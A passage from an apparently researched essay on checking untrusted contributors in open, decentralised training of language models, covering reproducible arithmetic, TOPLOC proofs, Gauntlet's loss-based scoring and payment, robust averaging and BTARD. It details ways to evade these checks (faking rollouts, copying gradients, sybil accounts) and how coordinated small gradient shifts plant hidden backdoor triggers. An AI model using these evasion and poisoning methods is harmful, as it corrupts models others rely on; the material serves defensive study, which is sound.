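The fixed order leaves part of the chip idle. In tests by Arun and colleagues, RepOps made training a Llama model with about a billion weights take 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. Training DistilBERT, a much smaller model, took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. Since Verde needs at least two copies of each run, a checked run of the Llama model on A100s would use about 3.3 times as much computing as an unchecked one.

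Even that figure is probably too low for most projects. The tests compared RepOps with ordinary training in 32-bit arithmetic, but developers often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The version that Arun and colleagues tested supported only 32-bit numbers and a single graphics chip per contributor, so it could not have reproduced the work of an INTELLECT-1 node, which had eight.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

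Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in any order, then round away the differences this causes. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer of the model to 32 bits. Two chips' results usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding makes them the same.

Two chips' results can still differ after rounding if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

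Copying every rounding direction from the trainer would create new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down will get 1. To prevent this, the trainer records a direction only if its value was well away from the rounded number, and otherwise marks the entry to be ignored.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of graphics chip, using an image-recognition model with 23 million weights and a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Every pair of chips produced identical weights. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These ratios may leave out the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic, because the paper describes the baseline only as training without rounding or writing to disk.

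The size of the log is the larger problem. For GPT-2, the log was 18 to 20 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that rate, training on a billion tokens would produce at least 35 terabytes of log. The auditor needed only about 21 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries an auditor with a different chip will need.

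Arun and colleagues criticise the size of the log and point out that rounding errors could spread beyond the extra digits, and then the auditor's numbers would no longer match. They say the log came from a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, but the original paper gives 117 million, so the log is even larger relative to the model than they imply.

| | RepOps | Recorded rounding |
|---|---|---|
| How do different chips get the same result? | They add in a fixed order | They copy the trainer's rounding |
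| Extra time for the trainer | 67% to 374% | 20% to 40% |
| Extra time for the checker | The same | 30% to 70% |
| Extra data for each step | None | 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2 |
| Number format in the tests | 32-bit | 64-bit, rounded to 32-bit |
| Work split across several chips | Not supported | Not tested |

Both methods still repeat the work. GIMPS avoided this with short proofs. Cryptographers have also developed proofs for model training, but these are far too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes for one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Training and auditing a similar step with recorded rounding took six seconds.

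### Rollouts are easier to check

*INTELLECT-2* describes a training run that avoided most of these difficulties by having outside contributors' computers produce only rollouts, in this case written attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Prime Intellect's own computers then used the rollouts to update the weights, so no contributor could send a false gradient. In each round, the contributors supplied 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. Their computers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training machines.

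A rollout takes less work to check than to produce. A language model writes one token at a time and runs all its layers for each. A checker already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens together, which uses a graphics chip much more efficiently. *INTELLECT-2* puts the advantage at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues put it at three to five times in practice. On the lower estimate, checking every rollout would add 20% to 33% to the work of producing them, and checking a random tenth would add 2% to 3%.

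Rollouts also stay usable longer than gradients. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training worked just as well with rollouts from weights up to four steps old. Sending INTELLECT-2's new weights, about 62 gigabytes, to all the contributors took an average of 14 minutes. The first rollouts arrived about ten minutes later in the run with shorter answers, and the checks usually took less than a minute. Meanwhile, the training machines worked on an earlier batch. The project could therefore reject a bad file before it affected the model, and did not need to roll the model back.

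### How TOPLOC works

The main check in INTELLECT-2 was TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues designed to show whether a computer had used the right model (*TOPLOC*, 2025). Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In the version of Llama with eight billion weights, each token's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and storing the hidden states for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

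TOPLOC instead keeps the 128 largest numbers from one hidden state every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It stores each set of numbers and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, a formula for a curve that passes through all 128 points. Each set takes 258 bytes, which the contributor sends with the text. The checker runs the text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest numbers and compares them with the values from the polynomial.

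Computers store numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a string of digits and a power of two. TOPLOC rejects the rollout if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the digits differ too much in the numbers whose powers match. In tests by Ong and colleagues, at most 28 powers differed when computers with different chips or software ran the same model and prompt. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

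Producing the proofs slowed contributors' text generation in INTELLECT-2 by only about 1%. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the results of the same tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how TOPLOC would perform on new hardware. They also compared chips using 400 prompts, and an error-free test of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%. Even a low rate matters because INTELLECT-2 penalised and expelled any contributor whose file failed. If just 0.1% of honest files had failed, a contributor who submitted 1,000 would have had a 63% chance of expulsion.

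### What TOPLOC leaves unchecked

TOPLOC can show that a text and its hidden states match, but not that the model wrote the text. A cheat can write an answer with a small model, then run it once through the correct model to produce a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the cheat must still do the correct model's computing, but they estimate that processing a finished text takes only a fifth to a third of the work of writing it. If the small model needs a tenth of the computing that the correct model would use to write the answer, the cheat still saves more than half of that computing.

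INTELLECT-2 checked for this trick separately by measuring how likely the correct model was to choose each token. Text from a smaller model contains many tokens that the larger one would almost never pick. To keep contributors from saving work by cutting answers short, the checker also required each answer to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model had at least a 10% chance of stopping. A formula based on the contributor's address and the round number assigned the problems, so contributors could not choose easy ones.

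These checks don't stop a contributor from writing several answers to an assigned problem and submitting the one that suits them. Karvonen and colleagues offer a way to prevent this, although they designed it for companies that run models for customers. The contributor and the checker use the same random seed to choose tokens, so an honest contributor can produce almost only one text. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched, and rounding caused most of the mismatches. The contributor needs to send only the text as proof. If the organiser assigned the seed, a contributor could no longer pick from several answers.

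TOPLOC also has trouble with small changes to the model. *INTELLECT-2* claims that it reliably detects quantised models, whose weights have fewer digits to save memory and time, but Ong and colleagues say the difference between 16-bit and 8-bit versions was small in early experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold failed to catch quantisation. When they fitted a threshold to each model, they could detect 4-bit versions from only a few tokens, so the weakness seems to lie in the threshold rather than the data that TOPLOC records. Their shared-seed test needed about 300 tokens to detect the same change.

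A contributor who keeps using old weights would avoid a 62-gigabyte download each time, and may be even harder to catch because the weights change very little between rounds. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a newer check, grail Proof, meant to catch outdated weights. It records four bytes for every token, based on 32 numbers from the hidden state, and adjusts its margin for different hardware. It can work only if that margin is smaller than the change from one set of weights to the next.

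Another weakness of TOPLOC is that it checks only the last layer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes attacks that change the model's earlier layers but have little effect on the last layer's largest numbers.

The most serious gap in INTELLECT-2 may have been in its checks on rewards rather than its checks on hidden states. Each rollout came with a reward, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training made the model more likely to write answers with high rewards. The listed checks only made sure that rewards fell within allowed limits, so a contributor could have run the correct model and still reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. The organiser can close this gap by calculating the rewards itself, which for a mathematics problem only means comparing the answer with the known solution.

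## Can contributors to training be scored, trusted and paid by results?

An organiser can also judge a gradient by its effect on the model, without repeating the work behind it. A scoring node measures the model's loss on some text, applies one contributor's gradient to a copy of the weights, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls, the gradient is useful. A gradient of all zeros, sent to avoid the work, leaves the loss unchanged.

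Measuring the loss takes far less computing than repeating the training, because training on a token takes about three times as much work as running the model on it. If a contributor trained on 400,000 tokens and the scoring node measures four losses on 20,000 tokens each, the check takes about 7% of the original computing. Rounding differences between chips barely affect the loss, so they don't matter here. Contributors can also improve on the prescribed method, for example by training on extra data, whereas a checker that repeats the work would treat the result as a mismatch.

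### How Gauntlet scores a gradient

Templar, a project in which anyone could help train language models, used a scoring system of this kind called Gauntlet. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a coin called TAO to contribute to models and evaluate others' contributions. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) put the network's market value at about $2.12 billion.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how Gauntlet works. In each round, every contributor receives a different portion of the training data, and has to upload a gradient during a short window at the end. The scoring node picks five contributors at random and calculates the improvement from each one's gradient:

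improvement = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w* − *βg*)

Here *L* is the loss on some test text, *w* is the current weights, *g* is the gradient and *β* is a small factor. The scoring node sets *β* below the learning rate of the real update because one contributor's gradient is noisier than the average of many, so a full step would raise the loss more often.

The scoring node makes this measurement twice, once on random text and once on text from the contributor's assigned portion. In the example below, contributor A trained on its assigned text, B copied A's gradient, and C sent zeros.

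| Contributor | Loss on random text | Improvement | Loss on assigned text | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.500 → 2.496 | 0.004 | 2.510 → 2.503 | 0.007 |
| B | 2.500 → 2.496 | 0.004 | 2.490 → 2.487 | 0.003 |
| C | 2.500 → 2.500 | 0 | 2.505 → 2.505 | 0 |

A and B do equally well on random text. A improves more on its assigned text than on random text, because a model usually gains most on text it has just trained on. B never used its assigned text, so its improvement there will be larger than on random text only about half the time.

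Each contributor has a data score that moves towards +1 after a pass, when the improvement is larger on the assigned text, and towards −1 after a failure, when it is smaller. Suppose the new score is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result (+1 or −1). A score of 0.50 would rise to 0.55 after a pass and fall to 0.35 after a failure. If A passes 80% of its tests, its score will average 0.6, while B's will average zero.

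The scoring node ranks the five contributors by their improvements on random text and uses the ranking to update a separate rating for each one. It does this with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games. A contributor's final score is this rating times the data score. If A and B both have a rating of 30, A's final score is 18 and B's is zero.

The scoring node also runs quick checks on a larger number of contributors. It checks that the gradient arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the contributor's weights with its own to see whether the contributor is more than about three steps behind. Each failed check cuts the data score by a quarter.

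### From scores to payment

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest final score from everyone's score, squares the differences and divides the payment in proportion to the squares. Suppose A scores 18, B and C score zero, and a fourth contributor, D, scores −6 because it failed more data tests than it passed. The differences are 24, 6, 6 and 0, and their squares are 576, 36, 36 and 0. A receives about 89% of the payment, B and C about 5.6% each, and D nothing.

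Under this formula, B gets paid for copying, and C for sending zeros, because D did worse. B could exploit this by registering another account that fails the data test on purpose. If that account scored −18, B's share would rise to about 15.5%. The project could prevent this by paying nothing for scores of zero or below.

Lidin and colleagues squared the scores to encourage people to run one strong account instead of many weak ones, but this doesn't always work. Ten accounts with equal scores and one graphics chip each earn more than a single account with all ten chips, unless it scores over 3.2 times as high as each of them. A rating based on ranks may not rise that far.

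Only the 15 contributors with the highest scores affect the model. Templar averaged their gradients with equal weight and left out the rest.

### What happened in the training runs

Templar first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The training used about 200 graphics chips, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*. Lidin and colleagues compared this model with one they trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. On two other tests, their scores differed by no more than half a percentage point.

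The loss of Templar's model fell faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that contributors were processing extra data or tuning their settings. By the end, the test scores no longer showed this advantage. Gauntlet pays for an immediate fall in loss, so contributors may have chosen settings that gave quick gains with little lasting benefit. We can't tell from this run, because nobody knows how much data each contributor used, and the total is only estimated at 100 to 200 billion tokens.

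Covenant-72B started training in September 2025 and used about 1.1 trillion tokens over roughly 6,200 rounds. The test results in the table come from Lidin and colleagues' report on Covenant-72B, which compares it with INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in data centres. MMLU consists of exam questions, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
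|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase on higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Still, an open run produced a model about as good as the data-centre models in the table. Gauntlet's contribution is harder to judge, because there was no comparison run without it.

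The figure of at least 70 contributors may also be too high. Lidin and colleagues counted account numbers and called the total a lower limit because an account can change hands, but one person can also hold several accounts.

Their report says that Gauntlet filtered out contributors it suspected of copying, but not how many. Learn Bittensor describes several kinds of misconduct at Templar. Some contributors copied others' gradients, and some built up a good score, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole network by sending gradients with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Gauntlet now rescales gradients before averaging them, so that no contributor can dominate the average just by sending large ones.

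Contributors also found honest ways to do more work than the organisers expected. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One* reports that the team shortened the time allowed for each round when it noticed contributors speeding up. This made the run faster, but it also reduced the reward for a faster program and put more pressure on slower contributors.

### How much can a small change in loss prove?

Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in a simulation with three contributors. One trained on 400,000 tokens per round, another on 800,000, and the third fell three rounds behind. Their raw improvements varied widely from round to round, but their ratings soon diverged.

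Those differences were large, and smaller ones take much longer to detect. Suppose one contributor's gradients lower the loss by 0.0005 more than another's on average, and random variation in the difference is typically about 0.002. A single comparison will rank the two correctly only about 60% of the time. Averaging 100 comparisons raises this to about 99%. If there are 50 contributors and the scoring node tests five per round, each contributor needs 1,000 rounds for 100 tests. At the 84 seconds per round that Learn Bittensor gives for Templar, that is about 23 hours.

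A fixed pass mark can make the problem worse. In an experiment in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), 30 contributors trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and two of them sent random noise. One version of the system paid the same amount to everyone whose gradient reached a fixed quality score, and late in training the noise regularly passed. Another version paid according to the score and continued to penalise the two contributors who sent noise.

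Gauntlet's rankings avoid a fixed pass mark, but someone comes last even if everyone is honest and nearly equal.

### Getting around the copying test

Templar's contributors can read each other's uploads, so a cheater can copy a gradient that arrives early and submit it before the deadline. The data test catches plain copies over time, but a cheater could copy a good gradient and then train briefly on their own assigned text. The copied gradient would lower the loss on random text, and the brief training would lower it a little further on the assigned text. The data test records only which improvement is larger, so a small difference may be enough to pass.

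The organiser could prevent this by having contributors upload encrypted gradients and publish the keys after the deadline. Someone with several accounts could still compute one gradient on all the text assigned to those accounts and submit it from each of them. Comparing the files would reveal identical gradients, but the cheater could add a little noise to each copy.

Another approach pays contributors for agreeing with each other. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that compares the signs of two contributors' changes, meaning whether each weight should go up or down. In the tests, zeros, random numbers, reversed signs and gradients that were only 25%, 50% or 75% honest never earned more than honest work. However, each test compared the contributor with an honest one. Two accounts that sent the same invented gradient would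 agree perfectly, as colluding hosts do in a BOINC quorum.

### Contributions that depend on each other

Gauntlet tests each gradient alone, although the model's update is the average of 15 gradients. Suppose 14 contributors improve the model's English and one improves its Welsh. If the random test text contains almost no Welsh, the Welsh gradient will rank last, even though it may be the most useful of the 15.

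A fairer method would measure what each contributor adds to every possible group of the others and take a weighted average, which economists call the Shapley value. With 15 contributors there are 32,768 groups, far too many to test in each round. The organiser could instead leave out one contributor's gradient at a time, which takes only 16 measurements. But if two contributors make the same useful change, removing either has little effect, so both look less valuable than they are.

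Scoring is harder still when each contributor holds only part of the model. A middle stage has no loss of its own, because the loss depends on the work of every other stage too. Pluralis-8B is one example, and *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another.

Some projects avoid the problem by comparing complete models. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that ran on Templar's former part of Bittensor from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Contributors trained their own copies of the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only after showing a statistically reliable fall in loss. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests. This is a clean test of the result, but it doesn't combine the losers' work with the winner's, and every contributor has to be able to train the whole model. Quinque and colleagues say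 that in an earlier Bittensor competition with whole models, paying only the winner encouraged people to hoard their models.

### Who checks the scoring nodes?

Scoring takes computing power, so the owner of a scoring node can also save money by skipping the work. Learn Bittensor's *weight copying in bittensor* explains that some owners copy other nodes' scores and still collect rewards. Bad contributors then stay longer, and good newcomers take longer to be recognized. If nine of ten nodes copy the tenth, their agreement adds no information.

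*PolyLink* (2025) describes a network that pays outsiders to run language models and compares each checker's score with the median. Persistently dishonest checkers lose the coins they deposited. The method assumes that fewer than a third of the checkers are dishonest. It works better against invented scores than copied ones, because a copied score is usually close to the median, while an honest but noisy one may not be.

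Nodes could publish a hash of their scores before anyone reveals them. A lazy node could still submit the previous round's scores, which would be nearly right if ratings change slowly. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a stricter method, designed for running models rather than training them, in which each checker commits to the numbers it calculated before it learns which ones it must reveal. Under a similar rule for training, scoring nodes could commit to the loss on every test text, then reveal a few of those losses for others to recalculate.

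Templar also depended heavily on one scoring node. Lidin and colleagues say that the node with the largest deposit selected the 15 gradients for each update and gave newcomers the location of the current model. Templar Research reported that during Covenant-72B's training, scoring nodes sometimes ran out of memory and contributors fell out of sync with the model.

In 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, left Bittensor, the network that issued the payments. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that the company accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder and a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of keeping far more control over the network than was admitted. The company also said that payments to its own projects had stopped. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation.

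### A rating compared with BOINC's host record

BOINC can reset a host's record after one bad result because its validator normally gives a definite answer. Gauntlet has to be more lenient, since an honest contributor's gradient sometimes fails the data test by chance. But it avoids one of the main weaknesses of adaptive replication, because it doesn't test contributors less often as their ratings rise. It chooses contributors for the full test at random, and runs the quick checks on the current top 15 in every round.

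The quick checks work well against someone who earns a good score and then switches off the machine. After five missed rounds, or seven minutes at Templar's speed, the data score falls to 24% of its previous value. Someone who switches to copying will keep a good score for longer, because copied gradients pass the quick checks. If the copier gets the full test once every ten rounds and 90% of the old score remains after each test, the data score takes about 66 rounds, or an hour and a half, to halve.

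Unlike a BOINC host's record, a Gauntlet rating depends on how fast other contributors are, so an honest contributor can fall behind. Learn Bittensor warns that anyone who runs only Templar's standard program will lose their place in the network. A good rating shows that a contributor's gradients lowered the loss, but it doesn't rule out hidden changes to the model's behaviour.

### Do deposits solve the problem?

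A project that requires deposits can punish an anonymous cheat by taking the deposit. Deposits also make it expensive to open many accounts or return after a ban, without requiring proof of identity. On Bittensor, scoring nodes put down deposits and face penalties for dishonest or faulty work. Lidin and colleagues describe no deposit for ordinary contributors, who risk only their ratings and future pay.

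Fining contributors fairly based on loss scores would be hard. If A passes 80% of its data tests and a single failure cost it the deposit, it would lose the deposit after five tests on average. The project could instead require at least 32 passes in each period of 50 tests. An honest contributor like A would then fail about one period in 400, while a copier that passes half of its tests would meet the requirement in about 3% of periods. With a test every ten rounds, each period would last about 12 hours.

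Even then, an honest contributor would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 100 days, and losing a large deposit would be a harsh penalty for that. It would be better to hold back each period's pay until the tests are complete. Copiers would lose nearly all their pay, honest contributors would lose about 1/400 of theirs, and nobody would need savings to join.

A project can also cancel all pay. Templar's next competition measured how efficiently contestants' training programs used graphics chips. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the project destroyed 95% of the rewards and gave the rest to the winner, but destroyed all of them if it detected anyone gaming the competition.

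Deposits are more useful against someone who doesn't care about pay, but they have to be large enough that losing one hurts. A wealthy attacker can still afford many of them, and a student with one graphics card may not be able to afford any. Deposits held in cryptocurrency can also change value quickly. TAO fell by about 18% when Covenant AI announced its departure, which would have reduced a $1,000 deposit to about $820.

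Paying by results already excludes many people, even in runs that don't need hardware like Covenant-72B's. In a related project that pays for rollouts, Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that the standard program produced about 128 rollouts per round on one A100, while the top contributor produced over 7,000. If the project paid in proportion to output, someone running the standard program on one A100 would earn less than 2% as much as the top contributor.

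## What if a contributor wants to damage the model?

Most known cheats in volunteer computing wanted rank or money, so they had little reason to care what answer they sent, as long as the project accepted it. But a trained model may itself be worth corrupting, because someone who can change its behaviour can affect everyone who uses it to write software or answer customers' questions.

A model is also an easier target for sabotage. To hide a radio signal from SETI@home, a saboteur would have had to receive the one job that contained it, without knowing which job that was. Even then, the telescope might have picked up the signal on another pass. In a training run with shared weights, a saboteur can use any contribution to damage the model, because all later steps build on it.

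A saboteur can try to ruin the model or to give it hidden behaviour. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider ruining the model less interesting, because the attacker gains nothing lasting from a useless model and the organiser can see that training is failing. However, much of the early research on defences dealt with that aim.

### Replacing the average

An organiser can't take a majority vote on gradients, because honest contributors train on different data and so send different gradients. The nearest equivalent is robust averaging, which combines gradients in a way that limits the effect of a false minority. The simplest version takes the median for each weight. If nine contributors send 1 and one sends −100, the average is −9.1, which moves the weight in the wrong direction, but the median is 1. As long as fewer than half of the contributors are hostile,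 the median stays within the range of the honest values.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no average with fixed weightings can tolerate even one hostile contributor. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything.) The proof assumes only that the attacker knows what the others send. If nine contributors send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −59, so that the ten values sum to −50. Giving the attacker a smaller weighting doesn't help, because it can send a more extreme number.

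The organiser could instead choose the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This method tolerates one attacker but not two. Suppose that eight honest contributors send 1, one attacker sends −1,000 and a second attacker sends −110.2. The second attacker's value is the average of all ten values, and the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the organiser chooses −110.2.

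Blanchard and colleagues' method, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant gradients. With *n* contributors, up to *f* of them hostile, Krum adds up each gradient's distances to only its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the gradient with the smallest total. In the example, each honest gradient has six identical neighbours and a total of zero, while the one at −110.2 is far from all the others.

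Krum needs more than 2*f* + 2 contributors to tolerate *f* attackers, so 17 contributors could include at most seven. The proof also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the random error in each contributor's estimate of it. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with 17 contributors the true gradient must be about eight times the typical error if three are attackers, and about 32 times if seven are. Contributors can reduce the error by using larger batches, but halving it takes four times as many examples.

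### Hiding among honest differences

These methods look for gradients that are far from the rest. Baruch and colleagues showed that several attackers working together can do serious damage with small changes that fall within the normal spread of honest values.

Suppose seven honest contributors send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for the same weight, so that their median and average are both 1.0. Four attackers all send 0.5. None of them stands out, since one honest value is lower, but the median of all 11 values falls to 0.6, while the average falls only to 0.82. Later in training, when the true slope is smaller, the same shift can reverse the direction of the update. If every value were 0.7 lower, the honest median would be 0.3, and the attackers would change it to −0.1.

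Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small image-recognition model with about a million weights. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. When a fifth of the contributors shifted their values by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, to about 20%. It fell by 45% with a trimmed mean, which averages only the values nearest the median, and by 28% with an ordinary average. The ordinary average did best because the honest majority diluted the shift, but a single enormous value can ruin it, so an organiser can't rely on it.

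The attackers estimated the normal spread from their own honest calculations, so they did not need to see other contributors' work. This works if everyone draws data from the same source.

### When honest contributors look like outliers

Robust averaging can also fail when nobody is attacking. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the training images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, an eighth a third, and so on. Each of 16 contributors calculated a gradient from one image at a time.

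Most gradients in any round came from the two most common digits. The median-based methods and Krum treated gradients from the other digits as outliers, so the model learned only the two common digits and its accuracy stopped at 75%, which was their share of the images. Language model training could have a similar problem with rare languages or subjects, whose gradients may differ most from the rest when the model has the most to learn from them.

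One image per gradient is an extreme case. With larger batches, each contributor's data would include more of the rare digits, and the gradients would be more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues think medians may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches, but they warn against them for unbalanced data or language tasks. In such data, a few examples often produce very large gradients, so the median differs from the average no matter how many contributors take part.

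### Using past gradients

An attacker who shifts every update slightly in the same direction is hard to detect in a single round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that treats each round separately can be left with an error that remains however long training continues. The organiser therefore has to track each contributor's gradients over time.

Their solution is to have contributors send a running average of their gradients, called momentum. If each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest gradient, random errors mostly cancel out and the spread among honest contributors shrinks to about 23% of its former size. An attacker's constant shift doesn't shrink, so a shift as large as the original spread is now more than four times the new spread. Attackers must therefore make much smaller shifts to stay hidden.

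The organiser then combines the running averages by centred clipping. It subtracts the previous round's result from each contribution, cuts any difference that exceeds a limit down to that limit, and adds the average difference to the previous result. Suppose the previous result was 0.9 and the limit is 0.5. If nine contributors send 1 and one sends −100, the differences are nine of 0.1 and one of −100.9, which the organiser cuts to −0.5. Their average is 0.04, so the new result is 0.94. None of the ten contributors can move the result by more than 0.05, but unusual contributions still affect it, so the model can learn rare digits.

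In tests with 25 contributors, this combination usually came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Five were hostile in most tests, and 11 in one. These tests went well beyond the proof for centred clipping, which covers only cases in which at most a tenth of contributors are hostile.

The method also depends on contributors keeping the same identity from round to round. If different contributors can be hostile in each round, the proof of permanent error applies to every method, including this one. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. That would suit a run like sahajBERT, but not one that anyone can join under a new name.

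### A design for open runs

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined centred clipping with repeated work and bans. Clipping limits the damage from each step, and random checks limit how many steps an attacker can take part in. Their method, BTARD, needs no trusted server. One step works as follows:

1. Each contributor calculates a gradient from a batch chosen by a public random seed, and publishes hashes of the gradient.
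2. Each contributor combines one slice of everyone's gradients by centred clipping. With 16 contributors, each handles a sixteenth of the weights.
3. The contributors jointly produce a random number. Each publishes the hash of a secret number, and they reveal the numbers only after all the hashes have arrived, so nobody can change theirs to influence the result.
4. The random number picks a few checkers and assigns each one a contributor, whose gradient the checker recalculates instead of computing a new one.
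5. If a checker reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. The group then bans the contributor if the gradient was false, or the checker if the accusation was false.

A contributor could also lie about the slice it combined. In centred clipping, the contributors' differences from the correct result add up to zero after they are shortened. Each contributor multiplies its shortened differences by the same list of random numbers and publishes the total. The group then checks that these totals add up to zero. The contributor that combined the slice must publish a hash of its result before it learns the random numbers, so it can't choose a false result that would pass.

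Some misconduct is visible only to its victim, such as when a contributor withholds its data from one other contributor. BTARD therefore lets any contributor remove another, but the one who does so must also leave the run. Attackers gain little from abusing this rule. If seven of 16 contributors are hostile and one uses the rule to remove an honest contributor, the hostile share falls slightly, to six of 14.

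Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD on an image-recognition model with 16 contributors, seven of them hostile. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then sent false gradients at every step. The test used two checkers per step, which took an eighth of the computing power. Each attacker had roughly a 7% chance per step of being assigned to an honest checker, so attackers would last about 14 steps on average. The group usually removed all seven within 150 steps, and the model regained its earlier accuracy after every type of attack, including Baruch and colleagues' small shifts. When the attackers sent false gradients only once every ten steps, they lasted about ten times as long, but the peak damage was smaller.

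A larger test used 64 computers, 31 of them hostile, to train the language model ALBERT-large. The group removed all the attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and training caught up after about 150. Computing costs limited this test to one run for each of two attacks.

BTARD assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are hostile, and its main proofs also assume that no new contributors join during training. Everyone needs access to the same training data so that the checkers can repeat the work. The checks compare hashes, so honest computers must also produce gradients that are identical down to the last digit. The 16-computer ALBERT tests used a single type of graphics card, but a run with many types would need something like Verde's fixed order of addition.

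Gorbunov and colleagues added a trial period for newcomers, during which the group checks their gradients but doesn't use them. A newcomer becomes a full member after a set number of approvals from randomly chosen checkers, and a single false or missing gradient leads to a ban. BOINC, by contrast, uses a new host's results as soon as another host confirms them.

The trial discourages attackers from splitting one computer between several accounts. If someone divides a computer equally between two accounts and each needs ten approvals, each account has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing. However, an attacker with enough computing power can pass the trial honestly, attack until the group bans them, and start again. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore recommend a trial long enough for the model to recover between attacks. In their main tests, a trial lasting a tenth of the training time would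 have been more than three times as long as the longest recovery. They describe this part of the design as a heuristic and offer no proof that it keeps training on course.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern. It then does what the attacker chose, such as following a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

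Ordinary measures of loss are almost useless for finding a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one text in a million and raises the loss on that text by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. In the earlier example of loss-based scoring, an honest gradient and one of all zeros differed by 0.004, which is 800 times as much. A scoring node also has no information about the trigger, so its sample would almost certainly contain no triggered text.

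Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant triggers. Twelve of 51 contributors taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and how often the trigger worked.

| Method of combining | Digits: ordinary accuracy | Digits: trigger worked | Photographs: ordinary accuracy | Photographs: trigger worked |
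|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | – | 59.6% | – |
| Ordinary average | 96.0% | 36.9% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 100% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

For digits, the trigger worked every time with both robust methods, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy fell further for photographs, but an organiser training a new model might not notice because they wouldn't know what accuracy to expect. The ordinary average again did better here, though a stronger version of the attack on the digits model made the trigger work every time with that method too. The models were very small, and the tests did not include centred clipping or random checks.

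### How many poisoned documents are enough?

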